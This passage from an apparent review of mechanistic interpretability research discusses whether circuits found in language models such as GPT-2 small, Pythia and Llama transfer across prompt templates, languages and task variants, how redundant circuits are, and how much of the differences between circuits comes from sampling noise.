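Franco and colleagues traced circuits on 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits split first by name order and then by language, so swapping the two names separated them more than translating the sentence did. Gemma's circuits split by language, with no clear grouping by name order. In both models, more closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and grammatical distance was 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma, but these figures come from only six pairs of languages.

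### Two groups of agreement prompts

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division using gradient-based scores. They used CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group but almost no shared edges between them.

Most templates shared their group with many others, as the dataset has 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. The researchers repeated the comparison with IOI and Greater-Than, and with Pythia-160M, and again concluded that the circuits depended on the template. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are weaker evidence because, even with 6,000 edges (nearly a fifth of the total), their faithfulness differed from 1 by more than 0.2 on average.

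The position of the noun that determines the verb may partly explain why agreement prompts divide into two groups. In a frame such as "The doctor from the cities", the first noun determines the verb, so attention heads have to carry its number to the end of the prompt. In "The doctors said the child", the verb depends on the last noun, which is already at the position where the model makes its prediction, so the model does not have to move the number from another token. If the two groups divide along this line, the low overlap reflects a difference in what the model has to do, which a researcher could have predicted from the sentences.

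Wu and colleagues also tested whether circuits could transfer between two prompts with different frames. Each circuit had just over 700 edges, and their Jaccard index was only 0.13. The scores below are the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
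| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit made the model favour the wrong form of the verb on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues emphasise this result, but the transfer in the other direction is just as informative. The teachers circuit preserved most of the preference for the right verb on the senators prompt, although it shared few edges with that prompt's own circuit.

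Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one transfer worked and the other did not. A low value shows that the selection procedure chose different edges, but not that the circuits compute different things or that one will fail on the other's prompt. The successful transfer also shows that the position of the deciding noun does not always prevent transfer.

### Whether a complete task circuit is out of reach

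Wu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers may never find all the circuits a model uses for a task. The model uses different circuits for different templates, and people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates, so researchers can never test them all. Wu and colleagues also conclude that, for the same reason, researchers cannot reliably steer the model's behaviour on the task by altering a circuit. An intervention that works on the templates researchers have studied could do nothing on another template or have the opposite effect.

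An unlimited number of templates does not by itself imply the first conclusion, because a few circuits could serve all of them. The 30 versions in the agreement dataset produced only two groups. How often a new template requires a new circuit matters more. If researchers tested 30 more templates, drawn at random from those that people use, and all of them fell into known groups, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of templates in use needed another circuit. Wu and colleagues did not measure this rate. Their evidence shows that averaging over a few convenient templates is risky, but not that the search for further circuits would never end.

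A researcher who knew about both groups could also look for a circuit using prompts from each. When Rai and colleagues looked for circuits on mixtures of two tasks, the circuits they found often remained faithful to both. A circuit found on both groups could cover the whole task, although it would not show that the model does the task in only one way.

The conclusion about steering is stronger, because an intervention that works on 90% of templates can still fail badly on the rest. Wu and colleagues mention attempts to control when a model refuses a request. The unusual wordings may matter most there, because someone trying to get around a refusal has a reason to look for them.

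But steering does not require a complete circuit. It can succeed if different circuits meet at a common point and the researcher intervenes there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction for grammatical number using English sentences, and it also changed the model's choice of verbs in Spanish. Wu and colleagues suggest trusting an intervention more when the circuits for different templates are more similar. The teachers and senators prompts show the limits of this approach, because overlap was equally low in a case where the intervention succeeded and a case where its effect reversed.

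Wu and colleagues also consider the use of several circuits a defect in current models. Their argument resembles Sun's appeal to Occam's razor, but they connect it to the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. They conclude that existing models, including those trained to have sparse weights, fall short of the ideal of one circuit per task.

Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would stop researchers from assuming that a model divides up prompts as people do. But each task would then have one circuit by definition, so researchers would learn nothing about the model from the claim that a circuit transfers across a task. The definition is informative only if researchers can predict which new prompts belong to the set before they look for the circuit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do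 this yet.

### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer directly by running circuits on prompts other than those used to find them. They made 32 variants of four tasks, keeping each task's relation between prompt and answer but changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, some IOI prompts named three people instead of two, some sentences were passive instead of active, and some used single letters in place of names.

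For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 new prompts. They then compared variants in pairs. A transfer failed if the circuit from the first variant scored lower on the second than the second variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could account for. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on the tasks it could do reasonably well. Adding the results for all three gives 136 pairs:

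| Task | Variants | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **32** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the pairs, which is evidence against treating a circuit from one variant as the circuit for the task. That evidence looks weaker if each direction counts as a separate test, because the circuit transferred in 172 of the 272 tests (63%).

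The totals are of limited use because the tasks differ so much, and entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Circuits transferred in both directions for every pair of sequence-completion variants, but for only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs. In this experiment, circuits transferred least well on IOI, the task researchers have used most to develop their methods.

Transfer in only one direction, which occurred in 86 of the 136 pairs, has two possible explanations, as Rai and colleagues point out. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's. If simple prompts need edges a and b and complex ones need a, b and c, the circuit for complex prompts works on both kinds, but the circuit for simple prompts works only on simple ones. This is compatible with the first view, in which a model adds inputs to an existing circuit when a prompt demands more. Alternatively, the two variants may use different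 mechanisms that share some parts. The transfer results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions are the clearest evidence for different mechanisms. Four are IOI pairs, with at least one in each model, and the other three are entity-binding pairs. The circuits in these seven pairs still overlapped considerably. Their median Jaccard index was 0.45, at which two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their edges. The median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so overlap alone could hardly distinguish those two groups.

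Successful transfer is also ambiguous. A circuit with 5% of a large model's edges may transfer because it happens to include edges needed only for the second prompt variant.

### The first box and the eighth

The most detailed case is entity binding, where the model has to name the object in a given box. Rai and colleagues made eight variants of the task that differed only in the position of the object the prompt asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

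Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps between 0.60 and 0.76, which fell steadily with distance to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Transfer weakened with distance in the same way. The results show no point at which the model switches from one mechanism to another, and they could describe a single mechanism whose parts change in importance along the list. It is also reasonable to say that the first and eighth positions use separate mechanisms if one compares only those two.

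A gradual trend like this can also make many transfers fail at once. Eight variants form 28 pairs, and the more distant pairs are likely to fail for the same reason. The 73 entity-binding pairs that did not transfer fully are therefore not independent findings about how models bind objects to boxes.

The loss is serious for anyone using a circuit, whatever causes it. A researcher who looked for a circuit only on questions about the first box would have a poor account of the model's behaviour on questions about the eighth, even though the questions would seem almost the same to a person.

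### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues respond by adding a step to the usual procedure. They call the approach data-driven circuit discovery. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. Cluster prompts whose edges have similar patterns of scores.
3. Average the scores within each cluster and find a circuit for it in the usual way.
4. Test whether the circuits differ in their faithfulness on different groups of prompts.

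The approach scores edges in the same way but averages the scores only after grouping the prompts. In the earlier example with four edges, the result would no longer depend on the proportion of prompts from each template. If the clustering separated the templates correctly, the circuit for A would contain a and either c or d, and the circuit for B would contain b and d.

The researcher also doesn't have to know in advance which differences between prompts matter. This helps with a model such as Gemma, where neither name order nor wording explained the families that Franco and colleagues found. Rai and colleagues report that clustering produced groups whose circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness across the four tasks and three models. They treat the groups only as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

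A clustering algorithm can divide any set of prompts into groups, even if the model processes them all the same way. Because the algorithm groups prompts by their edge scores, the groups will tend to have different top edges, so this difference cannot confirm that the grouping is right. Faithfulness on held-out prompts is a better check, but it needs a baseline because even random groups give somewhat different circuits. A cluster is evidence of a separate mechanism only if its circuit does worse on other clusters than circuits from random groups of the same size do on each other's prompts.

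Clustering can also separate prompts that use the same computation. If two heads can perform the same function and different prompts rely on different heads, the prompts' scores will differ.

### Several mechanisms in entity binding and arithmetic

Rai and colleagues also point to earlier studies that found several mechanisms within one task by examining what a model's parts do. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied entity binding in prompts that list facts such as "Ann loves pie" and then ask who loves pie. They found that models retrieve the answer in three ways. A positional mechanism uses Ann's place in the list, a lexical mechanism uses the word paired with her name ("pie"), and a reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to "Ann". The positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, and the other two compensate.

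This supports the claim that one task can involve several mechanisms, but it does not show that each prompt uses only one. A model can use all three on the same prompt and weight them differently depending on the position. A circuit found at one position could then contain every mechanism and still fail at other positions because the weights are wrong there.

However, the three mechanisms do not fully explain the results for the boxes. If the positional mechanism is strongest at both ends of a list, the circuits for the first and last positions should resemble each other more than they resemble the circuits for middle positions. But Rai and colleagues found the lowest overlap between the first and eighth positions. Unless the eighth object was far from the end of the list, something besides the mix of mechanisms must have changed with position.

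The mechanisms are divided more finely in arithmetic, where Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models rely on many simple heuristics instead of one general procedure. Individual MLP neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. The right answer gets the highest logit because several heuristics raise it at once. Naganna and colleagues later followed neurons of this kind across digits, code and word problems.

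Each calculation matches a different set of patterns, so a circuit made of neurons could change from one sum to the next. A circuit made of whole MLP blocks might stay the same, because the same blocks contain the neurons for many different heuristics. Rai and colleagues tested addition circuits of this coarser kind, and the circuits transferred in at least one direction for each of the five pairs of variants.

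## The view that different circuits can carry out the same computation

Two circuits may share few edges because the model works differently on two kinds of prompt, or because the model has several routes that do the same work and the discovery method kept a different one each time. Makou and colleagues defend the second explanation. In their view, a search returns one of many adequate subgraphs, and a small change in the prompts can lead it to return a different one.

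The weak version of this view is that a difference in edges is not enough to show a difference in mechanism. The strong version is that circuits with different edges usually carry out the same computation. Supporting the strong version requires evidence about what the circuits compute, which so far comes from a few simple tasks.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, other heads took over the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that other parts of the model partly compensate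 for many individual heads in later layers, but ablating one of these heads still changes the logits slightly but noticeably.

When two heads are interchangeable, ACDC keeps only one of them, so the result of a search is partly arbitrary. If one head works slightly better on rare words and the other on common words, a search on rare words could keep a different head from a search on common words, even though the full model uses both heads on every prompt.

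Backup heads contribute little until other heads stop working. A circuit that included them instead of the regular Name Mover Heads might score well on faithfulness, but it would describe what the model does after damage. So two circuits can be equally faithful even if one describes the intact model less accurately.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

It is possible to test every subgraph of a tiny network, though not of a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then found about 536 ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the neurons' activations.

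The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that much of the redundancy is spare capacity. Language models have far more components than these networks but also far more tasks, so the counts don't show how much spare capacity a language model has for any one task.

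Two subgraphs also count as different circuits if one is just the other with an extra connection, so many of the 85 circuits may be variations on a few routes.

Exhaustive tests on parts of real language models have given mixed results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, copying in all 12 activations changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

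Such pairs were common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when the preference was stronger (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. When the preference is slight, many different disturbances could change the answer. The experiment shows that several groups of neurons can change an answer, which is weaker than showing that several groups can produce one.

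He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a different result for attention heads in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one IOI prompt to another with a different repeated name. A set of heads passed if the model then switched to the first prompt's answer in more than 90% of cases. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed, and no single head did. GPT-2 small needed three heads.

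So a search for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer can have a unique result. But this test covers only the last step of the task, and several routes could still lead to the same two heads. Larger sets allow more alternatives, and a typical edge circuit has hundreds of parts.

### Copying rare and common words

In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues varied the prompts but kept the task the same. The task, which they also used to compare ACDC with EAP-IG, was to copy a word from a repeated sequence of random words, where the words' meaning could not help. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the Pythia models' training data, with frequency varying about 3.5-fold within each band. They used only lower-case words and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands and used common words more often.

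For each condition, they drew three separate sets of words and prompts and ran ACDC on each. With five models, this gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, so rare words were not much harder for them. The smallest model copied the right word between 30% and 67% of the time.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Difference | Transfer efficiency |
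|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 | 97% |

In the largest model, a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit overlap by about 0.37, but two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands therefore does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words differently. The word band does affect which edges ACDC keeps, since the difference is statistically reliable in all five models, but it accounts for very little of the disagreement between circuits.

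Most of the edges that varied were marginal. Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by their EAP-IG scores and set a cutoff at the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. Edges found in only one condition typically ranked at the cutoff or below it, while edges found in every condition ranked well above it. Slightly different prompts are enough to change which marginal edges stay in the circuit.

### Transfer efficiency and the shared core

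Makou and colleagues then tested whether the varying edges did anything special for their own band. They started from a strict core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one condition. Transfer efficiency compares how much this helped on different prompts:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition

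A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the added edges help equally on all kinds of prompt, and a value near 0 means that they help only on the kind they came from. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the kind of prompt they came from and by an average of 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.733 / 0.756, or 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01. Makou and colleagues call this combination of different structure and similar function "phantom specialization".

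Transfer efficiency may not isolate what they intended. They say the added edges are each found in only one condition, but in every model the accuracy gain on the home condition equals, after rounding, the whole accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. That would follow if they had added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. Transfer efficiency would then show how well whole circuits transfer and reveal less about the edges unique to one band.

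The average can also hide transfers that went badly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. If they are right, the model could still be using one mechanism for common and rare words, but a common-word circuit would leave out parts of it that rare words need.

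The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from a looser core, which includes every edge found in at least three of the five conditions. The strict core recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, the looser core closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. The circuits therefore had enough in common to do the task, even though few edges appeared in all of them.

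Makou and colleagues also identified what some of the shared parts do. The strict core contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and induction heads, which work together to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction. Many of the edges outside the core came from heads that attend to the first token of the prompt or spread their attention widely. Linking the shared edges to a known method of copying makes the case for a single mechanism much stronger than transfer scores alone would.

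### Swapping internal states between prompts

Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They ran the full model on two prompts with words from different bands, replaced the first run's residual stream at the last token with the second's, and checked whether the model then produced the second prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

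They interpret this as evidence that the model represents rare and common words in interchangeable ways. But the swaps usually worked best close to the final layer, such as at layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, and never worked in the first three layers. By a late layer, the residual stream at the last token may already contain the answer, so the swaps, like Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, mainly show a shared format for the result.

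Makou and colleagues did find one internal effect of word frequency. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, the prediction settled in a later layer for rare words than for common ones, and this delay was longest in the largest model. They could not explain the delay, but it is consistent with a model that performs the same steps on every input and finishes them in later layers for some.

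### A task with two known mechanisms

High transfer between bands would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference in mechanism. To check whether they could, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and output the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier tokens and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

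Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. So before they looked for any circuits, the researchers knew that the two rules used different parts of the model.

The same procedure gave very different results from those for word frequency. Circuits from separate searches on the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, but circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21. Accuracy fell from 0.999 on a circuit's own rule to 0.577 on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

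This shows that the tests do not always show high transfer. But the two rules are easy to tell apart, since one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It would be harder to distinguish mechanisms that share many heads, as the mechanisms for the two name orders in IOI might.

### The same test on verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the main parts of the experiment on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun at the start of a short prompt, with a noun of the opposite number in between. They compared three bands of nouns matched for length and again found little more overlap within bands than between them. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The pattern of larger circuits for rarer words did not recur, and in four of the five models, circuits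 for more common words transferred better.

Wu and colleagues used the same kind of task to argue for separate circuits. They found two groups of subject-verb agreement prompts whose circuits shared almost no edges. The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the nouns and kept the sentence frame, while Wu and colleagues changed the frame, which can move the noun the verb agrees with.

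The frequency experiments show that circuits can differ a great deal when the mechanism stays the same. Their main limit is that the prompts differed in how rare their words were, which seemed unlikely to change how a model copies them. The results therefore don't show that the mechanism also stays the same when circuits differ between templates, languages or positions in a list.

The experiments also covered only one family of models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so it could not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The researchers did not look for differences between features inside a head or MLP block. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the model has several independent routes or whether one route can lose different edges and still work.

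### Two IOI circuits with almost no shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for independent routes directly. They took a method called DiscoGP, which uses gradient descent to learn whether each edge should be on or off, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The search minimises a sum of four terms:

loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

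The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task, the sparsity term when the circuit has few edges, and the completeness term when the model fails without the circuit. The overlap term rises with each edge the circuit shares with the earlier one. The λ values weight the sparsity, completeness and overlap terms.

Two circuits found for IOI in GPT-2 small had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all other edges were zero-ablated. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, an overlap of 1.9%.

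Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are already active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which become active only after damage. Their own figures make this doubtful. When they ran the model with only the edges outside the first circuit, it chose the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Those edges include 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit, so if that circuit were an independent route, the model should usually have chosen correctly. Each circuit works in isolation, but the second can't keep the model working when the first is removed, either because it needs some of the 96 edges they share or because edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

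A smaller circuit from the same study illustrates how a subgraph can perform a task without showing how the model performs it. Chen and colleagues intersected the circuits from many searches and pruned the result to three edges. These edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

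Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, so in the full model it lowers the logit of the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, zero ablation removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it probably attends to all tokens about equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would then lower the logit for "John" more, and the circuit would predict "Mary". If so, the circuit solves IOI by counting names. It would not clearly favor either name on the DoubleIO prompts that Nainani and colleagues used, where both names occur twice, and would predict the wrong name on TripleIO prompts.

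Chen and colleagues also show that IOI doesn't always require these three edges. When they banned all three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on prompts with both name orders, but they again found small circuits that worked well when they searched on each name order separately. They take this as evidence that no core is indispensable. But a circuit for one name order could succeed by always copying the first name or always copying the second, an easier task.

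### Whether the model or the search creates the alternatives

Circuits also varied when Chen and colleagues left out the overlap penalty, so the penalty is not the main reason for the differences. Two other methods also gave varying circuits. The researchers changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within a layer, and they changed the random starting point for Edge Pruning, which also learns which edges to keep.

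| Search on IOI | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| DiscoGP without penalty | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC, resampling ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, rewarding only the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, matching all the model's probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 |

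Each version of DiscoGP was run 20 times. Few edges would be common to all 20 circuits even if any two circuits overlapped considerably, because an edge is excluded if a single circuit omits it. The total number of different edges found across the runs is more informative. Without the penalty, edges found in at least one circuit appeared in only three of the 20 on average, so the circuits did differ widely.

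The other rows show that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on how the search tests them. The edges that ACDC always kept made up 14% of an average circuit with zero ablation and 49% with resampling ablation, which disturbs the model less. In Edge Pruning, the share rose from 11% to 45% when the circuit had to match all of the model's output probabilities and not just give the right answer. Many of the alternative circuits therefore disappear under stricter conditions, but considerable variation remains, and some of it may come from redundancy in the model.

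Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, which assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If two sets of edges have nearly equal sums and the model's top answer leads the others by a wide enough margin, both sets give that answer. A model has so many possible sets of edges that some must have almost the same sum. But the theorem assumes that two such sets exist with little overlap, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out the interactions between edges in real models. The theorem explains how low-overlap circuits could arise, but it doesn't show how common they are.

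### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

If two circuits carry out the same computation, they should tend to fail on the same prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for IOI in GPT-2 small by varying the scoring method, ablation, corrupted prompts, measure of success and other settings, all taken from published work. Across the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, the median overlap between pairs was 4%.

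Mahale measured agreement on individual prompts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two circuits are right and wrong on the same prompts and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The average was 0.015. Low accuracy partly explains this, since a third of the circuits had only ten edges and near-chance accuracy. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

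Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. This figure needs the same correction for chance. Two circuits that make unrelated mistakes would agree on 79% of prompts if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time. The circuits in these models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%, so the agreement is about what unrelated mistakes would produce.

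Neither result settles whether the circuits compute the same thing. Pruning disturbs a model, so two pruned versions of one mechanism could fail on different prompts because they are missing different marginal edges. But similar average accuracy is weak evidence of a shared computation. The induction heads shared by Makou and colleagues' circuits are stronger evidence, because they show which steps the circuits have in common.

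### Failures that redundancy does not explain

Interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts, but often they don't. Wu and colleagues' circuit for a prompt about senators reversed the model's preference on a prompt about teachers. Rai and colleagues tested pairs of task variants, and in seven of those pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant.

Redundancy could still explain some of these failures. Circuits that are equivalent on one set of prompts may behave differently on another, as the three-edge circuit probably would when the names occur equally often. A search on the first set does not favor the circuit that also works on the second. The failure would then occur because the search picked a narrow circuit, while the model might use a broader one for both sets.

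Researchers could test this explanation by finding the smallest circuit that works on each kind of prompt and the smallest that works on both. If the model uses one mechanism for both kinds, the joint circuit should be hardly larger than the circuit for either kind alone. If it uses separate mechanisms, the joint circuit should need the parts of both. The comparison has to use the smallest circuits that work, because a larger circuit could contain two mechanisms at once.

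Redundancy in the search cannot explain cases where the full model changes its behaviour. GPT-2 small got some greater-than prompts wrong because it did not use the circuit that would have given valid answers, and phi-1.5 did much worse on Boolean expressions when Sun added redundant parentheses. Nothing had been pruned in either case, so the difference lies in how the model handled the prompts.

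## How much of the difference between circuits is sampling noise

A researcher might find one circuit using prompts with rare words and another using prompts with common words. The circuits would probably differ somewhat even if both sets of prompts had contained the same kind of word, because each set is only a sample. Before attributing the difference to word frequency, the researcher has to know how much the circuits would differ between two samples of the same kind of prompt.

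All three views depend on how much the circuits from two samples of the same template overlap. Suppose the circuits for two different templates have an overlap of 0.4. If circuits from two samples of a single template overlap by 0.9, the template probably affects which edges matter. If they also overlap by only 0.4, the comparison gives no reason to think so. In the word-frequency experiments of Makou and colleagues, circuits overlapped little more within a frequency band than between bands, which is close to the second case.

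Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured this variation directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and argue that researchers should report how uncertain it is.

### Variation in an edge's importance

They first measured how much an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. They patched edges in GPT-2 small on individual Greater-Than and IOI prompts, then divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect by its mean. The result was often close to 0.5. An edge with an average effect of 0.20, for example, might have a standard deviation of 0.10, so effects of 0.10 and 0.30 would both be common. When they used EAP's estimates instead of real patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

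Patching an edge on a given prompt measures its effect without estimation, so any variation in that effect across prompts comes from differences between the prompts. EAP approximates this effect, which adds error. A better scoring method can reduce that error, but the effect will still vary across prompts.

Averaging an edge's score over more prompts makes the average more certain. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean, and 15% for an edge whose standard deviation is 1.5 times its mean. Using 400 prompts would halve both figures.

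### How a cutoff magnifies small changes

A 5% error in an edge's score can move the edge into or out of the circuit if the score is near the top-k cutoff, but has no effect if the score is far above it. Suppose a researcher keeps 100 edges. Seventy score high enough to be included in every sample, and the other 30 come from a group of 60 with almost equal scores. If chance determines which 30 are included, two samples will have about 15 of them in common. The two circuits then share 85 of the 115 edges found in either, an overlap of 0.74, although no score has changed by more than a few percent.

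Replacing an edge changes the overlap more in a small circuit. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56.

The search that Méloux and colleagues used can also change a circuit's size abruptly. It starts with 30 edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until they connect the input to the output. A single missing edge can break the connection and force the search to add many others. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, five of the seven settings they tried gave circuits of 5 to 11 edges, but the other two gave 117 and 448.

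The mix of prompts can also change by chance. In the earlier example with four edges and two templates, the circuit consisted of edges a and c when more than 60% of the prompts came from template A, and of c and d when the share was slightly lower. If exactly 60% of a dataset comes from template A, some random samples from it will have a higher share and others a lower one, so some pairs of circuits will share only one edge out of three. These circuits differ because the templates do, even though the samples come from the same dataset, so low overlap between samples doesn't show that the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

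### Bootstrap samples, new data and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues then looked at whole circuits. They used EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. They changed the prompts in three ways:

- For bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset and put each one back after drawing it, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all.
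- For new data, they generated independent datasets from a wider range of prompts.
- For paraphrases, they replaced the prompts with reworded versions.

The researchers measured the overlap between every pair of circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap without verb agreement | Circuit error without verb agreement |
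|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published averages, in the first two columns of figures, cover different sets of experiments because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb agreement prompts. Leaving that task out of all three averages widens the gap in overlap between bootstrap resampling and the other two changes.

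### Whether the figures are comparable

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism holds up better when prompts are reworded. The figures are weak evidence for this because the experiments seem to differ in other ways.

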